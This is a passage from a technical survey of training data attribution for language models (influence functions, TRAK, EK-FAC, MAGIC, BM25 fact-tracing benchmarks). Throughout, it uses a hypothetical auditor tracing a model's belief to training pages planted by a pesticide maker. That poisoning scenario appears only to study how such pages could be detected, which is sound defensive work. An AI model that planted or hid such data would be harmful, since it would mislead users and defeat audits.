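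The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. Removing one document shifts the weights very little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because even a small move there would worsen the model's predictions on many other documents. The weights shift much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang tested this on a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every 7 in the training data seemed to help the model recognize a new 7, but including it showed that many of them were harmful.

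### Two examples with a single weight

Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and fits it to the values 1, 1, 1 and 5 using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$. The best fit is the average, 2. At that point the gradient for the value 5 is $2 - 5 = -3$, and the Hessian is 1. The weight therefore moves at a rate of $-1 \times (-3) = 3$ as $\varepsilon$ grows, and removing the 5 means setting $\varepsilon = -1/4$:

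$$3 \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) = -0.75$$

The true change is $-1$, because the remaining values are all 1. The formula underestimates this change because it uses the rate at the starting point, while the weight moves faster as the 5 counts for less. For an average of $n$ values, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so the error is negligible with a million values.

A second error appears when the auditor uses the formula to predict the change in a query's loss. If the query is the value 1, its loss at $\theta = 2$ is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 5 will lower the loss by 0.75. The loss actually falls by 0.5, to zero, the lowest value a squared error can have.

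Now suppose fifty documents have the value 1 and fifty have the value 0. The fit is 0.5. Removing one document with the value 1 lowers the fit to $49/99$, a change of about $-0.005$, which the formula predicts almost exactly. Removing all fifty documents with the value 1 lowers the fit to 0, a change of $-0.5$, but the formula's fifty predictions add up to only $-0.25$.

An auditor who read the scores one at a time could correctly conclude that no single document mattered much, but miss that the fifty together did. Language models seem to learn many answers this way, from many documents that each have a small effect. Grosse and colleagues scaled their scores so that a score of 1 means one more copy of a text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose scores they plotted, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1.

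### What the approximations do with curvature

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided building it by using an iterative method called LiSSA to estimate the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient. They could then multiply this result by each training gradient. But LiSSA can need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and it must be rerun for every query.

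The simplest alternative, gradient similarity, ignores curvature by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. It measures how closely the query gradient and the training gradient point in the same direction. A document still matters if it affects the same weights as the answer, but the method doesn't account for how strongly the other documents constrain those weights.

Several methods save memory by compressing gradients. The one introduced in *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients while reducing millions of numbers to perhaps a thousand. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives the resulting score as

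$$\tau(q) = \phi(q)^{\top} (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1} \Phi^{\top} Q$$

where $\phi(q)$ is the compressed query gradient, $\Phi$ stacks the compressed training gradients and $Q$ adjusts for how confidently the model predicts each training example. The small matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under assumptions about the model and data, that compressing $d$ dimensions to $k$ can shrink an example's influence score on its own prediction to about $k/d$ of its original value. The scores of unrelated examples shrink less, so with too much compression, a document that mattered may no longer stand out.

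TrackStar also estimates curvature from compressed gradients, but uses gradients from both the documents and the queries. It gives less weight to directions common to most queries, such as those for ordinary grammar, and then scales all gradients to the same length so that a few very large ones do not dominate.

K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately. For one token, a layer's gradient is the product of two lists of numbers: the activations entering the layer and the gradient at its output. K-FAC assumes that these vary independently, so it can replace the layer's curvature matrix with two much smaller matrices, one for each list. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full curvature matrix has 256 trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have 32 million in total.

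EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures how much the gradients vary along each one. Grosse and colleagues used it on the layers that hold most of a language model's weights. It was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster over several queries. Remeasuring may not be worth the extra computation, though. On models the size of GPT-2, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked documents almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97.

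All these methods look only at the end of training, or at a few saved checkpoints. Unrolling methods follow the training steps themselves. If a document shifts the weights at step $t$, each later step changes that shift, because the model now computes its gradients from slightly different weights. For plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the total effect is

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\varepsilon} = -\sum_{t} \eta \left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta H_s)\right] \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta_t)$$

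The sum covers the steps at which the model saw the document, and $H_s$ is the curvature at a later step. An earlier method, TracIn, leaves out the bracket and adds up gradient products from different checkpoints. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues object in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that, without the bracket, the order of the training steps makes no difference.

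SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), approximates the whole expression. It divides training into segments and treats the typical gradients and curvature as constant within each (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, 2025). *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this simplification by differentiating the answer backwards through every step the training program took.

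| Method | Treatment of curvature | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignores it | One gradient per document |
| TRAK | Estimates it from compressed training gradients | One gradient per document for each checkpoint, plus compression |
| TrackStar | Estimates it from compressed document and query gradients | One pass over the data to fit, then scoring |
| K-FAC | Uses two small matrices per layer | One pass over the data to fit, then scoring |
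| EK-FAC | Corrects K-FAC's estimate along each direction | A second fitting pass |
| SOURCE | Holds it constant within segments of training | Far less than following every step |
| MAGIC | Follows its effect through every step | About one training run per query |

Even when computing the curvature takes little compute, scoring every training text takes about as much as training the model did, because each text needs its own gradient. Grosse and colleagues tried keeping only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this could discard texts that made the same point in other words. They also compressed hundreds of query gradients so that they could use them all in one pass over the data. Even then they searched only a fraction of the training data, and they warn that they probably missed some texts more influential than the ones they found. An auditor looking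 for a few planted pages could miss them for the same reason.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation MAGIC needs when there are many queries. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can measure a weighted combination of queries. The paper's two methods, MAGE and SPELL, choose a small number of informative combinations and estimate the individual scores from them. The paper tests them on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

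### Does the formula answer the right question?

Koh and Liang found that the formula's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for logistic regression, a simple model with a single best fit. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly on neural networks in practice.

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, but developers usually stop before then. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and the Hessian is singular, meaning that it lacks the inverse the formula needs. Before training has converged, the loss may also curve downwards in some directions, which makes the formula give the effect the wrong sign.

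The usual fix, called damping, adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, but this may not be enough to offset negative curvature. Schioppa and colleagues found a curvature of about $-5$ in one image classifier, when typical values of $\lambda$ were around 0.0001. Researchers therefore often replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, $G$, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative. The middle factor in the formula becomes $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$.

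Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined why estimates still disagree with retraining. They found five sources of disagreement, three of which dominated:

- A network retrained from a random start can settle on a different solution.
- Damping keeps the estimate close to the finished weights, while retraining can move far away.
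- If training stopped early, retraining from the finished weights also trains the model for longer, which changes its answers whatever document is missing.

The other two, the straight-line approximation and errors in estimating the inverse, were much smaller. Bae and colleagues argue that the three large gaps are not really errors, because the formula accurately answers a different question. They call its answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

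$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta_T) + \varepsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta_T \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the weights at the end of training, whether or not they are a minimum. $D_i$ penalizes changes to the model's prediction on training example $i$, and the last term penalizes moving the weights. With $\varepsilon = -1/n$, the PBRF describes how the trained model would change if we pushed it to unlearn one document while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact rate of change for this problem.

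In tests by Bae and colleagues, influence functions predicted the PBRF much better than they predicted the effect of retraining. The researchers deleted randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, from the data for a small network that recognized handwritten digits, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes. The correlation was $-0.55$ for retraining from scratch, 0.22 for retraining from the finished weights and 0.98 for the PBRF. The negative correlation probably reflects a few extreme cases, since the rank correlation was 0.01. For a larger image network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81, in the same order.

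So the defence correctly explains what the formula computes. The PBRF works well for finding mislabelled examples, where the auditor needs only a list of documents to inspect, but it is less suited to establishing where a belief came from. Suppose that early in training a few planted pages taught the model to trust a fictitious safety institute, and thousands of later pages cited the institute's verdict on the pesticide. Retraining without the early pages might prevent the belief from forming. A small adjustment to the finished model might barely affect the belief, because the model would already treat the institute as reliable. Grosse and colleagues similarly concede that they expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit.

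Schioppa and colleagues are more pessimistic about retraining. They prove that the formula does not need a single best fit, since a slightly changed loss has a solution close to the old one, but retraining is not guaranteed to find that solution. Two training runs that differ by one document can diverge, and the possible gap grows exponentially with the amount of training. In their experiments with a language model and an image classifier, influence estimates became less accurate as training went on.

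They conclude that influence functions can predict what a limited number of further training steps will do. This is useful because they could correct a model's mistakes with only a few steps on the influential examples. For the marketing model, such a test would show only that the planted pages can still change the answer, not that they caused it.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic objection that a change in a model's weights need not change its behaviour. In their tests on fine-tuned models, influence functions often failed to trace harmful answers to harmful training examples. The query gradient partly meets the objection, since it converts a change in the weights into a change in the loss on a particular answer, but the loss can also change without the answer changing. Li and colleagues also made the plausible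 assumption that harmful examples were the most influential, and did not check it with the leave-one-out test, which retrains the model without individual examples.

### One model or an average of many

Retraining itself is not a perfectly clear standard. Two runs on the same data can produce different models, because the initial weights and the order of the documents are usually random. If a retrained model stops calling the pesticide safe, the missing document may be responsible, or the new random seed may be. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two by splitting the expected error of any estimate $\hat{f}$ of the model's output $f$:

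$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f} - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat{f} - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

The averages are over random seeds. A better attribution method can reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from the randomness of training. Such an estimate describes what a training recipe tends to produce, while an auditor usually wants to know about one model already in use.

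MAGIC removes the second term by fixing the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random 1% subsets of the training data, retraining with everything else unchanged, and comparing the new loss with MAGIC's prediction. For an image classifier, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a small Google language model that they trained on instruction data, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

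These results suggest that the drift Schioppa and colleagues describe can be avoided. However, MAGIC requires a smooth training routine, in which a slightly larger change to the data has a proportionately larger effect. Many standard routines are not smooth. MAGIC also requires the exact training program and the order of the data. The model's developer may have kept both, but an outside auditor is unlikely to get them.

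### Many documents with the same claim

Even exact influence scores can miss the effect of a group of training examples. The 1% tests provide little evidence about this, because the subsets were random. If fifty pages in a training set make the same claim, a random 1% of the data contains on average 0.5 of those pages, and the chance that it contains all fifty is about one in $10^{100}$. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the data.

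In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how repetition affects attribution by teaching a model invented facts. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK ranked at the top fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, while the share for EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

The model's confidence may be part of the reason. If a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the gradient of its loss contains the factor $1 - p$, which is only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Repetition tends to make a model more confident, so a document could get a low score because the model has learned the document's claim well. Yu and colleagues got better results by using a loss without this factor and by counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document.

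Those changes help an auditor find the documents but do not solve overdetermination, where either the trial reports or the planted pages would be enough to produce the belief. Let $T$ and $M$ now vary smoothly between 0 and 1 as the trials and the marketing pages gain weight in training. One function that gives the right result in all four combinations is

$$B(T, M) = T + M - TM$$

Its slope with respect to $T$ is $1 - M$, and with respect to $M$ it is $1 - T$. Both slopes are zero when the training data include everything. An influence function measures these slopes, so it would give both groups a score of zero. MAGIC computes the slopes more accurately, but it would also give zero. Retraining without both groups would show that together they matter, but the auditor would first have to know which documents belonged in each group.

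## What data attribution finds behind factual answers

An auditor who scores the training data for the answer "safe" gets a ranked list of documents and would probably read the top ten first. Each document might state that the pesticide is safe, have helped cause the model's belief, or be good evidence for that claim.

A document can state a claim, help cause the model's belief in it, or be good evidence for it without doing all three. A trial report may state the claim and be good evidence for it, although the model learned almost nothing from it. The manufacturer's planted pages state the claim and caused the marketing model's belief, but they are poor evidence. A shopping site that always lists the product next to mild garden soaps might help cause the belief without stating the claim. A table of raw trial results may be the best evidence, even though it contains no conclusion.

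Researchers have mostly measured whether attribution methods find documents that state a fact, because that is easiest to check. *TRAK*, for example, describes fact tracing as identifying the training examples that cause a model to generate a fact, but the benchmark it uses counts a document as correct if it expresses the same fact.

### Keyword search finds the statement

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built that benchmark. They took mT5, a Google language model, and trained it further on sentences from Wikipedia. They kept the facts that it got wrong before this training and right afterwards, because the sentences stating those facts had presumably taught them to the model. Each attribution method then had to pick out these sentences from a pool with about 300 distractors. The main score was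 the mean reciprocal rank,

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions and $\text{rank}_q$ is the position of the highest-ranked sentence that states the fact. A method that always put such a sentence first would score 1, and one that always put it second would score 0.5.

BM25, a standard keyword search included for comparison, beat the gradient methods even though it doesn't use the model. It ranks documents by how many words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, so it would return the same documents for any two models trained on the same text.

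Akyürek and colleagues suspected that real facts put gradient methods at a disadvantage. Sentences about a real fact tend to repeat the names in the question, which helps a keyword search such as BM25. mT5's original training data also included all of Wikipedia, so the model may have partly learned the facts already, which would leave little for the gradients to detect. They call this second problem saturation. To avoid both problems, they invented facts about made-up entities with several names each, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On these facts, a gradient method beat BM25.

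A model can also learn a fact from a sentence that only implies it. It could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from "Obama was born in Honolulu". The benchmark's labels for real facts mostly cover literal statements, so a method that correctly found the Honolulu sentence could get a lower score.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, made a much larger comparison with TrackStar, a gradient method that they introduced. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages of web text, and searched all of them for the sources of 5,415 facts. BM25 again had the higher mean reciprocal rank:

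| Test | BM25 | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, real facts | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Akyürek and colleagues, invented facts | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Chang and colleagues, Wikipedia sentences | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Chang and colleagues, all training passages | 0.69 | 0.34 |

Testing with a small pool of distractors can make an attribution method look better than it is. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK with 300 distractors per question, it scored 0.401, but against 19.6 million sentences it scored 0.001.

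They also tested whether the retrieved passages affected the model by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measuring how much more likely the correct answer became. TrackStar's passages raised its probability by an average of 2.11%, and BM25's by 0.83%. In the smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices.

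Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages that state a fact are often not those that most affect the model's answer. That is true of the finished model, but it is weaker evidence about where the belief came from. If the model had already learned a fact thoroughly from the passages that state it, one more training step on them would change little. Testing the effect of such a step also favours gradient methods, because they choose passages by estimating roughly that effect.

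Passages that do not state the fact can still suggest how the model reached its answer. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a political scientist in California with the same first name. The researchers suggest that in such cases the model may be guessing from an association between names and nationalities. An auditor using only a keyword search might find a page about Shumye's death and wrongly conclude that the model had learned the fact from it.

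Other passages seem to be noise. For the answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics. For facts that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in the training text, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names in it.

The same search can help explain wrong answers. The model got 1,592 of the questions wrong, and for 28.5% of these TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of those answers were correct alternatives. The benchmark listed Australia as the location of Victoria Park, for example, but London has a Victoria Park too. For most of the other wrong answers, the model seemed to be guessing from partial information.

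TrackStar's results matched the passages that state the fact more closely as models grew and trained on more text. A gap remained at 8 billion weights, but it may be smaller for today's models, which are much larger than the one in this experiment.

### Answers that come from a procedure

A model can answer some questions without having trained on a document that states the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare factual questions with simple mathematics. They scored 5 million training documents for two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, on 40 questions of each type.

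The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the larger model being asked more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. Some of the documents gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, so an English keyword search could have missed it.

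For the mathematics questions, by contrast, the top 500 documents contained the answer to 7.4% with the smaller model and to none with the larger one. They often contained the method instead. Documents with the formula or code for calculating the slope of a line ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others with different numbers.

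So an answer can have an identifiable source even if no document states it. If a model calculates how much pesticide to mix into 15 litres of water, the relevant documents may be ones that teach proportions. However, Ruis and colleagues searched only a small sample of the training data. They acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, but think this unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they also found steps of the worked answers in sampled documents that had not ranked highly.

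### Removing a fact's documents

*TRAK* also includes a retraining test, which removes the highest-ranked documents from mT5's further training and measures how much its factual accuracy falls. Sindlinger and colleagues instead removed sentences about known facts from the whole training set, and trained small models built like GPT-2 from scratch. Their experiment had three stages:

1. Filter. For each fact that a model had learned, they collected every training sentence that named both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also collected sentences naming only one of them, if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions.
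2. Retrain. They trained a second model without the collected sentences, and checked which facts it no longer knew.
3. Recover. For those facts, they checked whether influence scores on the original model pointed to the sentences they had removed.

The researchers tested one pair of models on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and another on Wikipedia. The facts came from a multiple-choice benchmark with about 32 possible answers per question. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it chose correctly under three wordings of the question. The researchers considered only facts whose entities appeared together at least ten times in the training text, which left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

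Removing the sentences lowered overall accuracy surprisingly little, from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia.

These net figures understate how many answers changed, though. The original Common Corpus model got about 113 of the 601 facts right, and the retrained model got 52 of those wrong, or 46%. It also got about 30 facts right that the original had missed. Some of these gains came from weaker competition from wrong answers. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to choose Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it chose Prague. On Wikipedia, the original model got about 660 facts right, and the retrained model got 261 of those wrong, or 40%.

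The sentences therefore mattered for many facts, but the models still answered correctly on more than half of the known facts without them. The filter could have missed sentences that used unusual names for an entity. The models may also have reached some answers without seeing the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and colleagues, who found that models could recall facts whose entities never appeared together in the training text. Christoph and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency towards common answers and to learning from related facts.

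In the recovery stage, the researchers ranked sentences by how much more they supported the correct statement than an incorrect one:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

Here $I$ is the influence score, $z$ is a training sentence, and $s^+$ might be "Paris is in France" and $s^-$ "Paris is in Germany". Subtracting removes the influence the two statements share, such as influence from sentences that merely have the same grammar. They then measured precision at 10, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that named both entities. The best results were 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. The same methods did better on some points of grammar, reaching 86% for sentences like "There are few cars."

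In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these mentioned a correct entity. A few contained the relation but not the right answer, such as "capital of" together with Germany for a question about France.

### Failure or diffuse grounds

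These results could mean that influence functions fail to find the source of a belief. They could also mean that the belief comes from thousands of sentences, most of which do not state it and each of which contributes only a little.

Some of the errors do look like failures. The fragments probably rank highly because the researchers scaled every gradient to the same length, which makes a single mention of Buenos Aires count for more in a three-word fragment than in a long sentence. The podcast about comics is hard to explain as a source for a fact about Cadillac. Sindlinger and colleagues calculated precision only for facts that the model lost after filtering, where the removed sentences should have mattered most.

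That last point is weaker than it looks. The removed set included many sentences that named only one entity, which the precision score counted as misses. A fact could have disappeared because sentences that influence functions ranked highly were removed. The researchers also trained each model only once, so some facts may have been lost by chance. The Common Corpus model gained about 30 facts, so such chance changes could be common.

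The scores are also far better than random. If 100 sentences in a pool of 5 million mention both entities, a random list of ten would include one of them about once in 5,000 tries. A list where two of the ten mention both is therefore a strong sign that the method is detecting something relevant.

The best evidence for diffuse grounds comes from grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns, such as choosing "themselves" over "herself" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, then retrained the model without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences. For all 15 patterns in all five models, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage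 points.

Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most words with the test questions did less damage. So did removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern itself, in the five cases that had enough of them. At least for grammar, then, sentences that look like misses can be real causes. Many of them shared part of the pattern's structure.

Facts may work differently from grammar, because a rule of grammar applies to millions of sentences while a minor poet's birthplace may appear in only a few. Sindlinger and colleagues did not run the equivalent test, which would be to retrain a model without the highly ranked single-entity sentences. They do cite experiments by Nadkarni, Cohen and their colleagues in which removing or disguising mentions of an entity made it harder for models to learn facts about it. Many of the single-entity sentences probably did contribute, and the rankings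 probably also contained a good deal of noise.

Even a sentence that contributed to a belief may not be a reason for it, just as a brain lesion can cause a belief without justifying it. Chang and colleagues asked their model for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, and the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam, which is a decent reason to think he spoke Dutch. But a sentence that mentions Paris in passing gives no reason to think Paris is the capital of France. It may only make the model more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a city.

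If a belief rests mostly on a few of the listed pages, an auditor should be able to change it by removing them from the training data. But if it rests on thousands of passing mentions, removing the pages that state it might do little, as with the facts that survived filtering. Concluding that those pages never mattered would repeat the mistake about overdetermination, since the pages and the passing mentions might each be enough to produce the belief.

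### Facts with a known source

Researchers can rule out diffuse grounds by using invented facts. Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, an open model, facts it could not have learned elsewhere. In one task, each made-up function always returned the same value. In the other, made-up rules sent objects to different queues. For example, a vehicle might go to the Birch or the Cedar queue depending on whether it had stalled. Only the documents that stated a fact could have caused the model's belief in it, so any method that ranked other documents higher was wrong.

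Two gradient methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did well on the functions when one document stated each fact, but got worse as repetition increased. The other gradient methods never found more than 35% of the right documents. On the queue rules, no gradient method found more than 32%.

The researchers then added distractors to the function task, documents worded like the test question but about irrelevant functions. TRAK's results fell to about zero. This would matter for the pesticide auditor, because a training set may contain thousands of pages with the question "Is this pesticide safe?" about other products. BM25 did well throughout, since each function and rule had distinctive words. The number of different facts in the training data made little difference.

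Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the usual training loss, $-\log p$, which is called cross-entropy. Here $p$ is again the probability of the correct next token. They compared this loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The slopes of the two losses with respect to $p$ are

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big(-\log p\big) = -\frac{1}{p}, \qquad \frac{d}{dp}\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right) = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

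The first slope is the second multiplied by $1-p$. The same factor carries over to the gradients with respect to the model's weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Suppose a planted page contains the sentence "Growers in Ohio agree that it is safe." After fifty such pages, the model may give "safe" a probability of 0.99 but "Ohio" only 0.3. Cross-entropy multiplies the gradient for "safe" by 0.01 and the gradient for "Ohio" by 0.7. If the two gradients were otherwise the same size, "safe" would count one-seventieth as much as "Ohio", even though "safe" is the word that makes the claim and "Ohio" is incidental.

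Averaging makes this worse because a document's score normally combines all its tokens, and only a few of them may express the fact. The researchers therefore tried calculating gradients from the log-odds instead of cross-entropy and scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens.

They tested these changes on plain gradient similarity, using function documents, with fifty documents for each fact plus distractors. The standard method found 1% of the right documents. Using only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, and using only the log-odds raised it to 35%. With both changes, it found all of them. Across six methods and all the tasks, the two changes together raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

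The researchers also returned to the real facts that Akyürek and colleagues had used. As in the retraining test from *TRAK*, they removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model, which measured which documents caused its answers rather than which ones stated the facts. A larger fall in accuracy means the method found documents that mattered more. With the largest number of documents removed, using the log-odds increased the fall for TRAK from 8% to 40%. Using the log-odds and keeping only the top tokens increased it from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Almost all the improvement came from the log-odds, since keeping only the top tokens changed the results by at most six points.

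So part of the earlier poor performance was a fixable flaw in the scoring. Sindlinger and colleagues used the standard loss and scored whole sentences, so their 19% might rise with better scoring. It might also stay low if passing mentions really do matter. We can't tell which from Yu and colleagues' results, because their retraining test did not measure how many of the removed documents stated the fact.

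Scoring individual tokens also helps when attributing toxic language to training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues removed the 10% of training documents that influence functions linked most strongly to toxic output. Toxicity fell by at most 10%. Many of the documents were harmless apart from a few words. When the researchers instead penalized the model for learning dense clusters of influential tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

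The experiments by Yu and colleagues have limits. Every answer was a single token, and the models learned the facts in a short, separate round of training, unlike the long training in which models learn most of what they know. The best number of tokens to keep also differed between tasks. The researchers could check their choice of number against the right answer because the facts were invented, but an auditor of a real model wouldn't have the right answer to check against.

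BM25's success in these experiments depends on distinctive words. *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, introduces FakeWiki, a benchmark designed to make shared words less helpful. It has 3,537 invented Wikipedia-style articles, along with paraphrases and "anti-documents", which stay on the same topic but omit the facts needed for the answer. The best existing search method put the right article in its top ten 35.0% of the time. A program the researchers trained to match answers with supporting articles did so 52.2% of the time, averaged over nine models and five ways of asking.

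That program learns which document supports an answer, not how the model would change without it. This matters little for an invented article, which should be the only source of its facts. With the marketing model, though, such a program could rank a careful trial report first because it supports "safe" most clearly, even if the planted pages caused the belief.

### Where stated confidence comes from

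Data attribution can also help explain how confident a model says it is. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) introduced a method for this called TracVC. The researchers asked models factual questions, then asked for the probability that each answer was correct. For each case, they used BM25 to find ten training documents similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a probability and the model's reply. They then used gradient similarity to compare how strongly each group influenced the stated confidence.

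The main result is the ratio of wins to losses for documents about the question when each is compared with every document about confidence. For OLMo2-13B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, the ratio was 0.78, so documents about the question won about 44% of comparisons. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42, a win rate of about 59%.

Some documents that influenced a model's confidence had nothing to do with the question. When Xia and colleagues asked about the genre of the musician Foxy Brown, documents that merely contained words like "confidence" strongly influenced one model. The ratio tended to be higher for questions the model answered correctly. The researchers suggest that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

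If so, a model that is "95% sure" a pesticide is safe may have learned the number from text about being sure, and an auditor could not use that number to measure how much evidence supports the belief. But the finding is tentative, because the researchers did not retrain any models to check it. OLMo2-13B's average influence scores were instead higher for documents about the question, so the conclusion depends on how one combines the scores. BM25 also chose the candidate documents by matching words, so the method could not detect a contribution from documents without matching words.

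### Agreement between methods

An auditor might reasonably become more confident in a result when two attribution methods agree on it. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested how often methods agree by comparing 12 of them on 35 models, using 1,000 training documents each time. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, a separate model that measures similarity of meaning, or shared words.

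Methods that used different kinds of information mostly disagreed. In one test, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one measured shared words and the other measured similarity of meaning.

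Agreement between two gradient methods is therefore weak confirmation, since both may make the same errors. BM25 and a gradient method can disagree even when both work properly, because the keyword search may have found a statement of the claim while the gradient method found a cause of the belief. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. For example, a manufacturer accused of planting pages might prefer a method that ranks the toxicology trials first.

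### Text matches and unlearning

Some tools search for matching text instead of estimating causes. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds passages in a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. It searches the full training data of three OLMo models, several trillion tokens in all, and returns matches while the user waits. By comparison, Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens because scoring the full training data with gradients would have taken too long.

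A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model learned the claim from it. The wording may be common, or the model may have put the sentence together from other sources. A search for exact wording also misses documents that make the same claim in other words. It could still be very useful to the pesticide auditor. If the model described the product with an odd phrase that otherwise appears only on the manufacturer's planted pages, that would be a strong clue that the model learned the claim from those pages.

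Matlin and colleagues use the term "corroborative attribution" for finding sources that support an output, and "contributive attribution" for finding data that shaped the model's behaviour. A text match is corroborative, although users may easily mistake it for contributive attribution.

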